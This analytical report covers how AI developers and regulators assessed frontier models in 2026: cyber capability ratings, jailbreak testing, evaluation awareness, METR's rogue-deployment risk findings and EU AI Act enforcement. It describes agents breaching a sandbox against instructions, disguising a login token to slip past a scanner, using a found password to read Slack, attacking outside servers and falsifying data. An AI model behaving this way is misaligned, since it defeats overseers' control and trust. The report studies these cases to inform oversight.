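OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for "Critical" cyber capability, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find flaws unknown to the software's makers in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks (zero-day exploits), at every level of severity and without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

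On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was Critical, making it the first OpenAI model to receive that label.

One piece of evidence was ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and gives credit for up to 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the program. Astra scored 100%, but it may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered two previously unknown flaws during the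 test.

The tests closest to the definition used real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

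The security company Irregular got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

On a strict reading, this evidence does not quite meet the definition, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. Irregular may have had stricter standards for a hardened target, or given Astra less time and fewer subagents. OpenAI still made a sensible choice in a close case, because wrongly labeling a model Critical loses some customers time, while wrongly withholding the label could put a powerful attack tool in anyone's hands. OpenAI also treats its scores as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

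### Limits on access

The Critical label required OpenAI to protect against people misusing Astra and against Astra acting without permission, which is a risk even before release. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, did not restart until 28 August.

Most customers get a version of Astra that refuses much security work. A small group of testers could use its advanced cyber skills first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to verified defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. When asked for a program that proves a flaw is exploitable, Astra completes 2.4% of tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders still face restrictions, and Astra fully completes only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests for them.

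Attackers can try to get around these limits with jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for Sol. Other filters have to catch the rest. OpenAI searched the full system for new jailbreaks and found some that produced help with writing exploits. It says it has dealt with them. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

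Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue. Software that connects to Astra directly does not have this option, so a false alarm during the night would end the billing agent's work for that night.

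### Would Astra overstep unasked?

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break rules without an attacker's help. In the hardest ExploitGym tasks, which were central to the Hugging Face incident, it planted a second flag on a server that the agent had no permission to attack. Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a serious attack on that server in more than half of the runs, while Astra never did.

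In another test, an agent with a browsing task came across a simulation of the agents' message board, with messages urging it to reveal private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. The test measures how agents respond to messages from other agents, which tests of isolated agents miss. It does not cover cooperation between agents working for the same user, which OpenAI says it has noticed inside the company.

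OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to agents. It kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn and had Astra and Sol each produce that turn, with a language model imitating the tools. A second model then checked for conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a service's password and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system.

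Astra's rate is about one flag per 1,600 tasks. But the replay covered only the final turn of each task, so it may have missed problems that build up over a long run.

Astra did worse in AISI's simulations. It attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not make clear whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs when they forbade internet use.

### What short tests missed

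OpenAI had already seen a model pass its tests and then misbehave over a long run. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model designed to work on one problem for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI let some of its staff use it under supervision.

One of its tasks came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a flaw, found one and posted its entry. Earlier models had given up at this point. A test with a thirty-minute limit would have ended while the model was still looking for a flaw, and the model would have appeared fully obedient.

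OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method. One was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which built on the idea and credited the source. An unauthorised act by one company's agent had changed the work of another company's agent, though nobody had arranged for the two to cooperate.

In a different task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked its command because it contained a login token. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and had its program rejoin them while running. It openly said it was doing this to get past the scanner. Splitting text is harmless in itself, so a safeguard that approves or blocks one action at a time can easily let it through.

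OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. It also gave users more control over long sessions and added software that reviews the whole run and can pause it. Then it restored limited access. OpenAI reports that better results on the new tests coincided with safer behaviour in use, which is good evidence that the tests reflected real behaviour. But tests made from past failures mostly catch similar failures, and OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of tests can cover every possible failure.

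OpenAI published the post on 20 July and reported no serious evasion of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, its staff discovered that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The two reports do not contradict each other, because the post was about staff using one model and the attack came from test runs. But anyone who read the post as a general account of OpenAI's control over its agents would have greatly overestimated that control.

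### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report on 28 September, attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

Weeks earlier, OpenAI had claimed respect for scope as one of Astra's main improvements. A good result for one version is apparently weak evidence about the next, even when the two share a name. Astra's release was difficult because it had too much dangerous skill to release without stronger safeguards, whereas the reported problem with GPT-6.1 was what it did without permission. A policy with thresholds only for capability would not have caught the GPT-6.1 problem.

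### When the model suspects a test

Astra's good results are meaningful only if it behaves the same way when it doesn't think it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators usually measure it by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.

In OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its more artificial scenarios. Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At its highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

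In one of Apollo's scenarios, a simulated research job, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol, the older model, did so in 36 of 100. If Astra had recognised the test in half of its runs, to take an illustrative figure, and falsified no data in those, all 17 cases would have come from the other 5,000 runs. Its rate in those runs would be 0.34%, still far below Sol's 36%.

But the calculation counts only suspicion that the model writes down. If Astra had silently recognised the test in 99% of runs, the 17 cases would come from the other 100 runs, a rate of 17%. Nobody can find the right figure by reading transcripts. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

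A better method is to reduce the model's awareness and see what changes. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's February 2026 card for that model. When Anthropic suppressed awareness that the model had not expressed, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. The awareness had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was, but it did not explain all of its good behaviour. The effect may be much larger or smaller in Astra.

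OpenAI tried two simpler checks. When it left out every replayed task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. It also asked Sol to pick the real run from pairs containing one real and one replayed run. Sol chose the replayed run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. So the replays were fairly realistic, at least to Sol, but Astra might notice clues that Sol misses.

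These checks make it likely that Astra is better behaved than Sol on ordinary coding work. They provide much weaker evidence of how often Astra would misbehave when the stakes are high and it believes the situation is real. Monitoring deployed agents could partly make up for this, but OpenAI's results suggest that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's did.

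### Claude Opus 5.5 and the automation of AI research

Whether a model can automate AI research is much harder to establish than whether it can hack, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Anthropic has to judge the ability to automate research for each new model, including Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. The standard is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress as a result of AI. The cards for earlier models show how Anthropic applies this standard.

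Anthropic began with sets of tasks. Its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists difficult software repairs and a series of research problems, such as speeding up the small programs that do a model's calculations, training a language model, teaching a four-legged robot by reinforcement learning and writing a new compiler. It also lists a survey of staff who used the model.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the autonomy tests had become too easy by then, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey's wording included the possibility of a "drop-in L4" (an entry-level researcher) within three months, given modest improvements to scaffolding or tools. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily do that job, and therefore that the risk of it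 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research was very low.

OpenAI still relies on tasks to answer the same question. One of its tests contains 41 real faults from its own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 (78%), below the level at which OpenAI would rate the model's research ability as High. Fixing these faults is closer to real work than solving an artificial puzzle, but all 41 have a known solution, and a researcher must also decide which experiments are worth running.

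### What can sixteen colleagues show?

A survey of staff can cover what these tasks leave out. People who have worked with a model for weeks know whether it loses track of a project, chooses pointless experiments or needs constant correction. If they all thought it useless for research, a benchmark result would be a poor reason to conclude that it was about to replace them.

Sixteen answers are still very few. Even if Anthropic had picked the sixteen people at random and all of them had answered no, up to 17% of the whole staff could have disagreed without making that result surprising. The dissenters might also be the people who know most, since someone who has built an unusually good scaffold may get far more out of a model than the average colleague. A yes from one such person should count for more than a no from several routine users.

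The answers are also not independent. The respondents talk to one another, share an employer and know that answering yes could complicate a release. And to forecast the next three months, they have to imagine tools that nobody has built yet.

The question about replacing a researcher also doesn't match Anthropic's standard, which is about speed. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and an agent makes it ten times faster. The whole job then takes 55% as long, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast, but every member of staff could still truthfully answer that the agent can't replace a researcher.

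Asking people how much faster they work has the opposite problem. Heavy users of Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported a median gain of about twofold and an average of more than threefold, so a few must have given very high figures. But a person who writes code twice as fast may spend the saved time waiting for experiments to finish, so the company's progress may barely change. People may also misjudge their own gains, particularly with a tool they enjoy using.

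A larger, anonymous survey would help, but an experiment would help more because it would measure acceleration instead of collecting opinions about it. Anthropic could randomly assign real research tasks to be done with or without the newest model, then measure how long they took and how good the results were. This would be slow and would take up some of its researchers' time.

### Approval by comparison

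Anthropic can avoid some of this work when a new model is no stronger than one it has already assessed, an approach the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative assessment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic stresses that the model does not advance the frontier set by its larger models. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares the model's research ability with that of Claude Mythos 5 and finds that Opus 5 is not close to substituting for research scientists and engineers. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5's own misbehaviour as "very low", partly because the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already given that rating.

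Comparing a new model with an older one saves effort, but a mistake about the older model carries over to the newer one. Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 offers some outside support, reporting that METR's testing was consistent with the company's conclusion, but the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described greater uncertainty after incidents in cyber evaluations. Doubts about Fable and Mythos weaken the case for any model approved by comparison with them. If Opus 5.5 is stronger than the models before it, a comparison can't establish how risky it is, and Anthropic needs direct evidence, which its saturated tasks no longer provide.

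Zvi thought releasing Opus 4.6 was the right decision, but he warned that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not reach the right decision for Opus 5. He has a point about the process, because a developer can be right to approve a release even if the evidence would have looked much the same had approval been a mistake.

### An outside look at four companies

Developers also use their best agents internally, often before release, where customers and most outside testers never see them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed these agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It looked at the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without the knowledge or permission of people at the company.

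The four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning. They also gave METR private information on how they used and controlled their agents. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could approve which non-public evidence METR published. METR says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

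METR based its argument on the agents' means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions the agents could carry out, motive is why they might try, and opportunity is whether conditions inside the company would let them. A rogue deployment requires all three, so a company can reduce the risk by removing any one. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had all three. The advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now adds in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that this was not the case six months earlier.

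The report also documents 44 incidents of agents cheating, exceeding their instructions or otherwise misbehaving. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the incidents came from published documents such as system cards, companies' private reports to METR, and METR's own tests. To judge motive, METR also considered what the companies' training rewarded, the results of red-teaming, and experiments on models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks and artificial demonstrations.

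Much of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour is of the kind that METR discounted. METR's preference for real incidents makes sense because models so often recognise tests. But neither the 44 incidents nor the eleven cases from the live laboratory give a rate of misbehaviour. A company that looks harder for misbehaviour will also find more of it, so a longer list of incidents may reflect better supervision.

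The weakest step in the argument is the inference from cheating to motive. An agent that looks up a hidden answer behaves as if it wants to finish its task, which is very different from wanting to run in secret. The July attack supports METR on opportunity, since OpenAI's agents pursued an unauthorised project for days before anyone stopped them. It supports METR less on motive, because those agents were still trying to pass a test. The attack also shows that even this limited motive can cause a serious breach.

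### Companies as judges of their own models

There are strong practical reasons to let developers judge their own models. They have the unreleased versions, the training records and the staff who understand them. When OpenAI's testers searched for jailbreaks in Astra, they could read the model's private reasoning and the rules behind its filters, and one part of the search alone used about 200,000 hours of computing on powerful chips. Outsiders had much less to work with. Apollo got three days, and AISI could not finish one set of agent tests. A developer can also act at once, as OpenAI did when it paused training and later shelved GPT-6.1.

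The objection is that the same company chooses the threats, sets the thresholds, picks the tests, decides what counts as enough, and makes money if it releases the model. This can distort the result even if everyone is honest. For example, OpenAI is considering retiring two tests of biological skill on which Astra exceeded the warning level, because it thinks they have become too easy to be informative. That is a normal reason to retire a test, and OpenAI still gave Astra a High rating for biology. But an outsider would have trouble telling whether such a decision was sound or just convenient for the company.

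Some of OpenAI's decisions went against its immediate interest. The Critical label delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted what the company could sell. But security teams also learned from the label that Astra was the most capable hacking tool OpenAI had ever made. That may have been good publicity, so the label isn't clear proof that OpenAI was impartial.

The judgement that the safeguards were sufficient is more worrying, because it allowed the release and the full report behind it is private. OpenAI also revised the public card six days after launch to explain more fully that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model will behave reliably elsewhere. The correction was welcome, but customers and journalists needed it at launch.

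Outside review would therefore add most at that step. Reviewers would need the full safeguards report before release, enough time to attack the safeguards themselves, and the right to publish their conclusions without the company's approval. METR's work with the four companies meets these conditions only in part, since METR saw private evidence but the companies controlled which parts of it became public. Reading the company's evidence would not be enough to check Anthropic's judgement about AI research, because that judgement relies on the opinions of sixteen employees, which an outsider cannot verify the way they can verify an exploit, by rerunning it.

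## What regulators ask: EU information requests and the US pre-release review

Regulators can sometimes set the terms on which they see a developer's private records, while outside reviewers such as METR need the developer to accept the terms. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand records from AI developers, test their models and impose fines. The United States relies on developers to hand over new models voluntarily before release.

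### What the AI Act requires

The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and its AI Office handles daily enforcement. One part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, these rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough that a failure or misuse could cause harm across the EU.

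Article 55 sets out these extra duties. The company must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming), and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also record serious incidents, report them to the AI Office, and secure the model and the machines that hold it. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, notes that releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt a company from these duties.

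The Act doesn't specify how to test an agent. A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, provides more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It lists possible sources of risk for companies to consider, and several matter for agents: the capability to operate autonomously, the propensity to collude with other AI systems, and the tools a model has access to. A company that took this list seriously would therefore test groups of agents as well as single ones.

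### Written questions and the AI Office's own tests

A request for information is a formal set of written questions from a regulator to a company. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, the Commission can ask a company for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to judge whether it is complying. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

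An evaluation is a test of the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to run one to check a company's compliance when written answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The AI Office doesn't have to send questions before an evaluation to investigate systemic risks.

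The European Commission adopted detailed rules for these tests on 20 July 2026. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand a model's weights and source code, and access to the servers that run it. Testers may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it, and may have every level of access the company's own staff have. The company must remove technical limits that would seriously hinder the test.

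The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do. A developer that could read the test questions in its logs might train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the test much less useful. But if a test agent escaped, as AISI's did in July, a developer without those logs would have less evidence for tracing it, so the Commission would need to keep good logs of its own.

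The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but the people with the most practice at testing frontier models often got it by working with the companies that make them. The regulation does not automatically exclude anyone who has had such a contract.

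etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. Legal access is of little use without such facilities.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests in late August, about three weeks after its powers took effect. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August.

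The requests can't have gone out on 29 August. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* appeared on 26 August, and in it Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests had gone out that week. Mätzler also has direct knowledge, because his firm represents AI companies in their dealings with the AI Office. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

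The requests covered safety and security, as well as copyright. EU regulators asked companies how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Regulators also asked how companies comply with EU copyright rules and what data they had used for training.

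More than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, received requests. The Commission did not publish their names. Euractiv and the Mondaq article both use the figure of 30 for the copyright questions, so far fewer companies may have had to answer questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, but that the Commission had not written to every company because it was already in close discussion with some. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

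### Did the companies have to answer?

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which left their legal force unclear. According to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, a Commission spokesman also called them simple requests when he explained why he would not name the companies. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The company must answer only if the Commission makes the request by formal decision.

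The AI Act has a similar distinction, but according to the Mondaq article it applies to AI *systems* that the AI Office supervises directly. For general-purpose *models*, Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, under which the provider "shall supply the information requested". Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply. Based on the text of the Act, the August requests were therefore binding, whatever their title.

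The Commission may still be slow to fine a company for not answering. According to Euractiv, the Commission first sends a second request, and a company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. A company that missed the first deadline would therefore have broken the rule but might have had another chance to answer, which probably explains much of the confusion.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the safety rules, giving incorrect or misleading information, and refusing access for a test. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond.

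It can also keep a model off the market while it investigates if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the initial evidence suggests a breach of the Act.

### Further questions in November

By 9 November, all the companies had replied to the August requests, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The AI Office was analysing the answers, which it had not published.

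On 6 November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, this time about the summer's incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them, and what each company had changed afterwards. (Bloomberg places these questions in October, but Virkkunen herself gave the date when she spoke to Portuguese journalists three days later.)

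The companies had already sent incident reports, as the Act requires. Virkkunen told journalists that these did not give the Commission a full picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says the two companies replied on 24 November, which would be 18 days after the questions. KultureGeek is a minor site and the only source for that date. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in early December that both companies had answered and that officials were assessing the replies. It also cites unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal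 proceedings in December or January.

In October the Commission had only asked the two companies questions, though several outlets described it as already investigating them. By early December it had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty.

### What written answers can establish

Regulators can use written questions to learn how a company makes decisions, which no test of its model can reveal. For example, a regulator could ask why OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue in June after an alert about the agents' message board.

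A regulator can also ask for records that already exist, such as the minutes of a release meeting or an outside tester's full report. These records are usually better evidence than an explanation written for the regulator, because the people who wrote them did not know the regulator would read them.

Under Article 91, the company is also liable if its written answer is wrong or incomplete, even if lawyers sent it. Suppose a company tells the Commission that someone watches every long agent run, and a leaked rota later shows that nobody worked at night. The Commission can fine the company for the false answer without having to prove that the monitoring was inadequate, which might take months of technical argument.

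Asking a company questions is a poor way to measure a model's capability. If the Commission asks whether a model can attack a corporate network without human help, the company may answer that it could not in the company's tests. That result depends on the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts. Even if the Commission asks about all these details, it learns only what the company tried, or what its staff believe if the evidence is a staff survey.

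Honest answers may also be wrong. In the days after the Hugging Face attack, a truthful reply from OpenAI would have left out the attack, because the company had not yet discovered its own role.

The public usually knows even less than the regulator. The AI Agent Index, a survey of what developers disclose about 30 agents, found no published internal safety test results for 25 of them and no published information on third-party testing for 23. Some of those developers may have run good tests and kept the results private. Regulators can request information to distinguish these developers from those that ran no tests, which the Index could not do from published material alone.

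Regulators with different duties will ask about different harms. The August topics did not include what personal data agents read or where they sent it, which a data protection authority would naturally ask about. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, also made enquiries in 2026.

### How to check the answers

A regulator's most direct check is to ask another organisation for its logs and compare the times and actions in both sets of records. For each of the summer's break-ins, at least one other organisation had logs, such as the company whose servers the agents entered or the contractor that built the test. An agent can alter its own record, as some did in July, but it would have more trouble altering its victim's as well.

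Employees and customers can also contradict an official answer. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI companies, and a separate channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model. These businesses may see failures that the developer can't, as when the firm that runs the billing agent has the invoices and the developer has only its own record of the conversation.

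The Commission asks how many incidents there were, and two incomplete lists give a better estimate than one. Suppose a company reports 20 incidents, and victims and journalists independently find 10, of which 6 are on the company's list. The company seems to have caught about 60% of the incidents that outsiders found. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 20 / 0.6, or 33, and about nine are on neither list. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if serious incidents are more likely than others to appear on both lists. They probably are, because both the company and outsiders would tend to notice a break-in that shuts down a server.

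Reading a random sample of transcripts is a much weaker check on rare events. If the Commission randomly sampled 1,000 of the roughly 141,000 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, it would have only about a 2% chance of including at least one of the three that reached real systems. It would need about 89,000 runs for a 95% chance. It would do better to search all the runs for signs of contact with outside addresses, using its own software, and compare the results with the company's.

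A careful check takes time and skilled staff, and it relies on companies keeping their records. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that in March 2026, before the Commission had enforcement powers, an official complained that larger companies were hesitant to share information. The threat of a fine may have changed that. All the companies answered the August questions, though only the AI Office can judge how complete their answers were.

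If the answers don't settle an important question, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92. Using both methods is stronger than using either alone, because testers can learn from the written answers which version to ask for, which safeguards should be active and what the company claims to have found, and then check whether the claim is true.

### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

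OpenAI and Anthropic may have a legal defence. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the summer's break-ins happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches for this reason.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act will apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

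Under this position, if two companies ran the same careless test in the same weak sandbox and only one company's agent happened to escape, only that company would come under the Act, although both took the same risk. A duty that begins when an agent escapes also comes too late to make the company build a better sandbox.

There are at least two stronger arguments for applying the Act. For one, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the Act does not exempt tests in real-world conditions. If a company knowingly gave its agents a route to the internet, the Commission could argue that the conditions counted as real-world, even if the company replied that it never intended such a test.

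The other argument relies on Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's unnamed sources similarly suggest that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. On this view, the breach would be the poor assessment, which happened before any agent escaped, so the two careless companies would be treated alike.

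Even this argument may not cover every model. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, and only a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. Article 55 applies much more clearly to Sol than to the research model. If a court agreed that the Act does not cover unreleased models, the law would have a serious gap, because a company would have fewer duties for its most capable and least tested systems than for its products.

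### A law written before agents

Some critics think the Act would fit agents badly even if its scope were clear. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice because it was written before highly capable agents existed.

They argue in part that the Act's measures fit agents poorly. The Act requires accuracy in high-risk systems, which makes sense when each output is right or wrong. But an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and the risk of fraud, and there may be no single correct decision to compare its choice with. The Act also requires robustness, but it focuses mainly on technical backups, such as a backup server, which don't help if the agent's goal has slowly shifted over a long run.

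They also object to how the Act divides responsibility. The company that makes a model must deal with misuse, while a company that builds an agent from it has only general cybersecurity duties. The Act's list of attacks for builders to guard against includes poisoned training data but not prompt injection, the more obvious danger for an agent that reads email.

Supervision is also divided. According to the Mondaq article, the AI Office oversees general-purpose models and the AI systems that a model's own developer builds from them, while national authorities oversee most other systems. If a small software firm builds the billing agent on another company's model, and the agent sends customer records to a stranger, the cause may be partly the model's tendency to follow hidden instructions and partly the firm's decision to give the agent access to every file. Neither authority would automatically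 see both causes.

The Act's rules on human oversight assume that someone can halt a system safely, but Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that an agent's actions may be impossible to reverse. Stopping the billing agent prevents further payments but does not reverse those already made, and stopping it halfway through a database change may leave the records in a worse state.

Their most relevant objection is that some risks arise only from the interaction between agents, when no single output is harmful. The Code of Practice acknowledges such risks but does not specify how to reduce them or whether a model's developer is responsible for them. They published this objection in May 2026, two months before a harmless request for ideas brought OpenAI's agents together.

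The Commission says the Act can keep up. According to Arab48, Virkkunen argued that the EU has sufficient tools because the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. She also pointed to the scientific panel's 60 experts, whose recommendations the Commission uses, and to guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long evaluation takes.

She has a good point about the general duties. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks without listing every way an agent might cause them, so it covers a message board that nobody had imagined when Parliament passed the law. A detailed list of attacks would have become outdated much faster. Gardhouse and Oueslati themselves propose better standards and guidance from the AI Office, which could fill many of the gaps without a new law.

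But a general duty is hard to enforce if nobody has explained what satisfies it. A company accused of ignoring contact between agents could reply that no official document specified what to test. The AI Office is at least following the subject. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Office gave the Act's advisory forum an overview of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Guidance for companies to test, for example, how agents respond to messages from other agents would answer the critics more convincingly.

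### The American review

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 91 for AI models. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does the testing. The government finished a framework for the reviews in August but did not publish it.

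| | EU request for information | EU evaluation | US pre-release review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials receive | Documents and written answers | Access to the model, possibly including its weights | Access to the model |
| When | At any time after the duties apply | When answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Up to 30 days before release |
| May the company refuse? | No, it risks a fine | No, it risks a fine | Yes |
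| Are the rules public? | Yes | Yes | No |

An advantage of the American approach is that officials test the model before customers have it. Thirty days is ten times as long as Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra, but it is a maximum, so a developer could offer much less. Even a month is short for studying agents that may work for days and change as they collect memories.

The review also begins too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Questions about how a company runs its own tests might have done more to prevent the attack if they had been asked early enough.

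A company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse even a voluntary request, especially when the White House asks it to hold back a release, as it reportedly did with OpenAI and Anthropic. Informal pressure can work faster than an EU investigation, but it leaves the company without a deadline, a written reason or a court to appeal to.

Virkkunen said in November that several American states were conducting their own investigations, according to ECO. The federal government may be less welcoming of her questions. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could add to the tension.

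### Should the rules for testing be secret?

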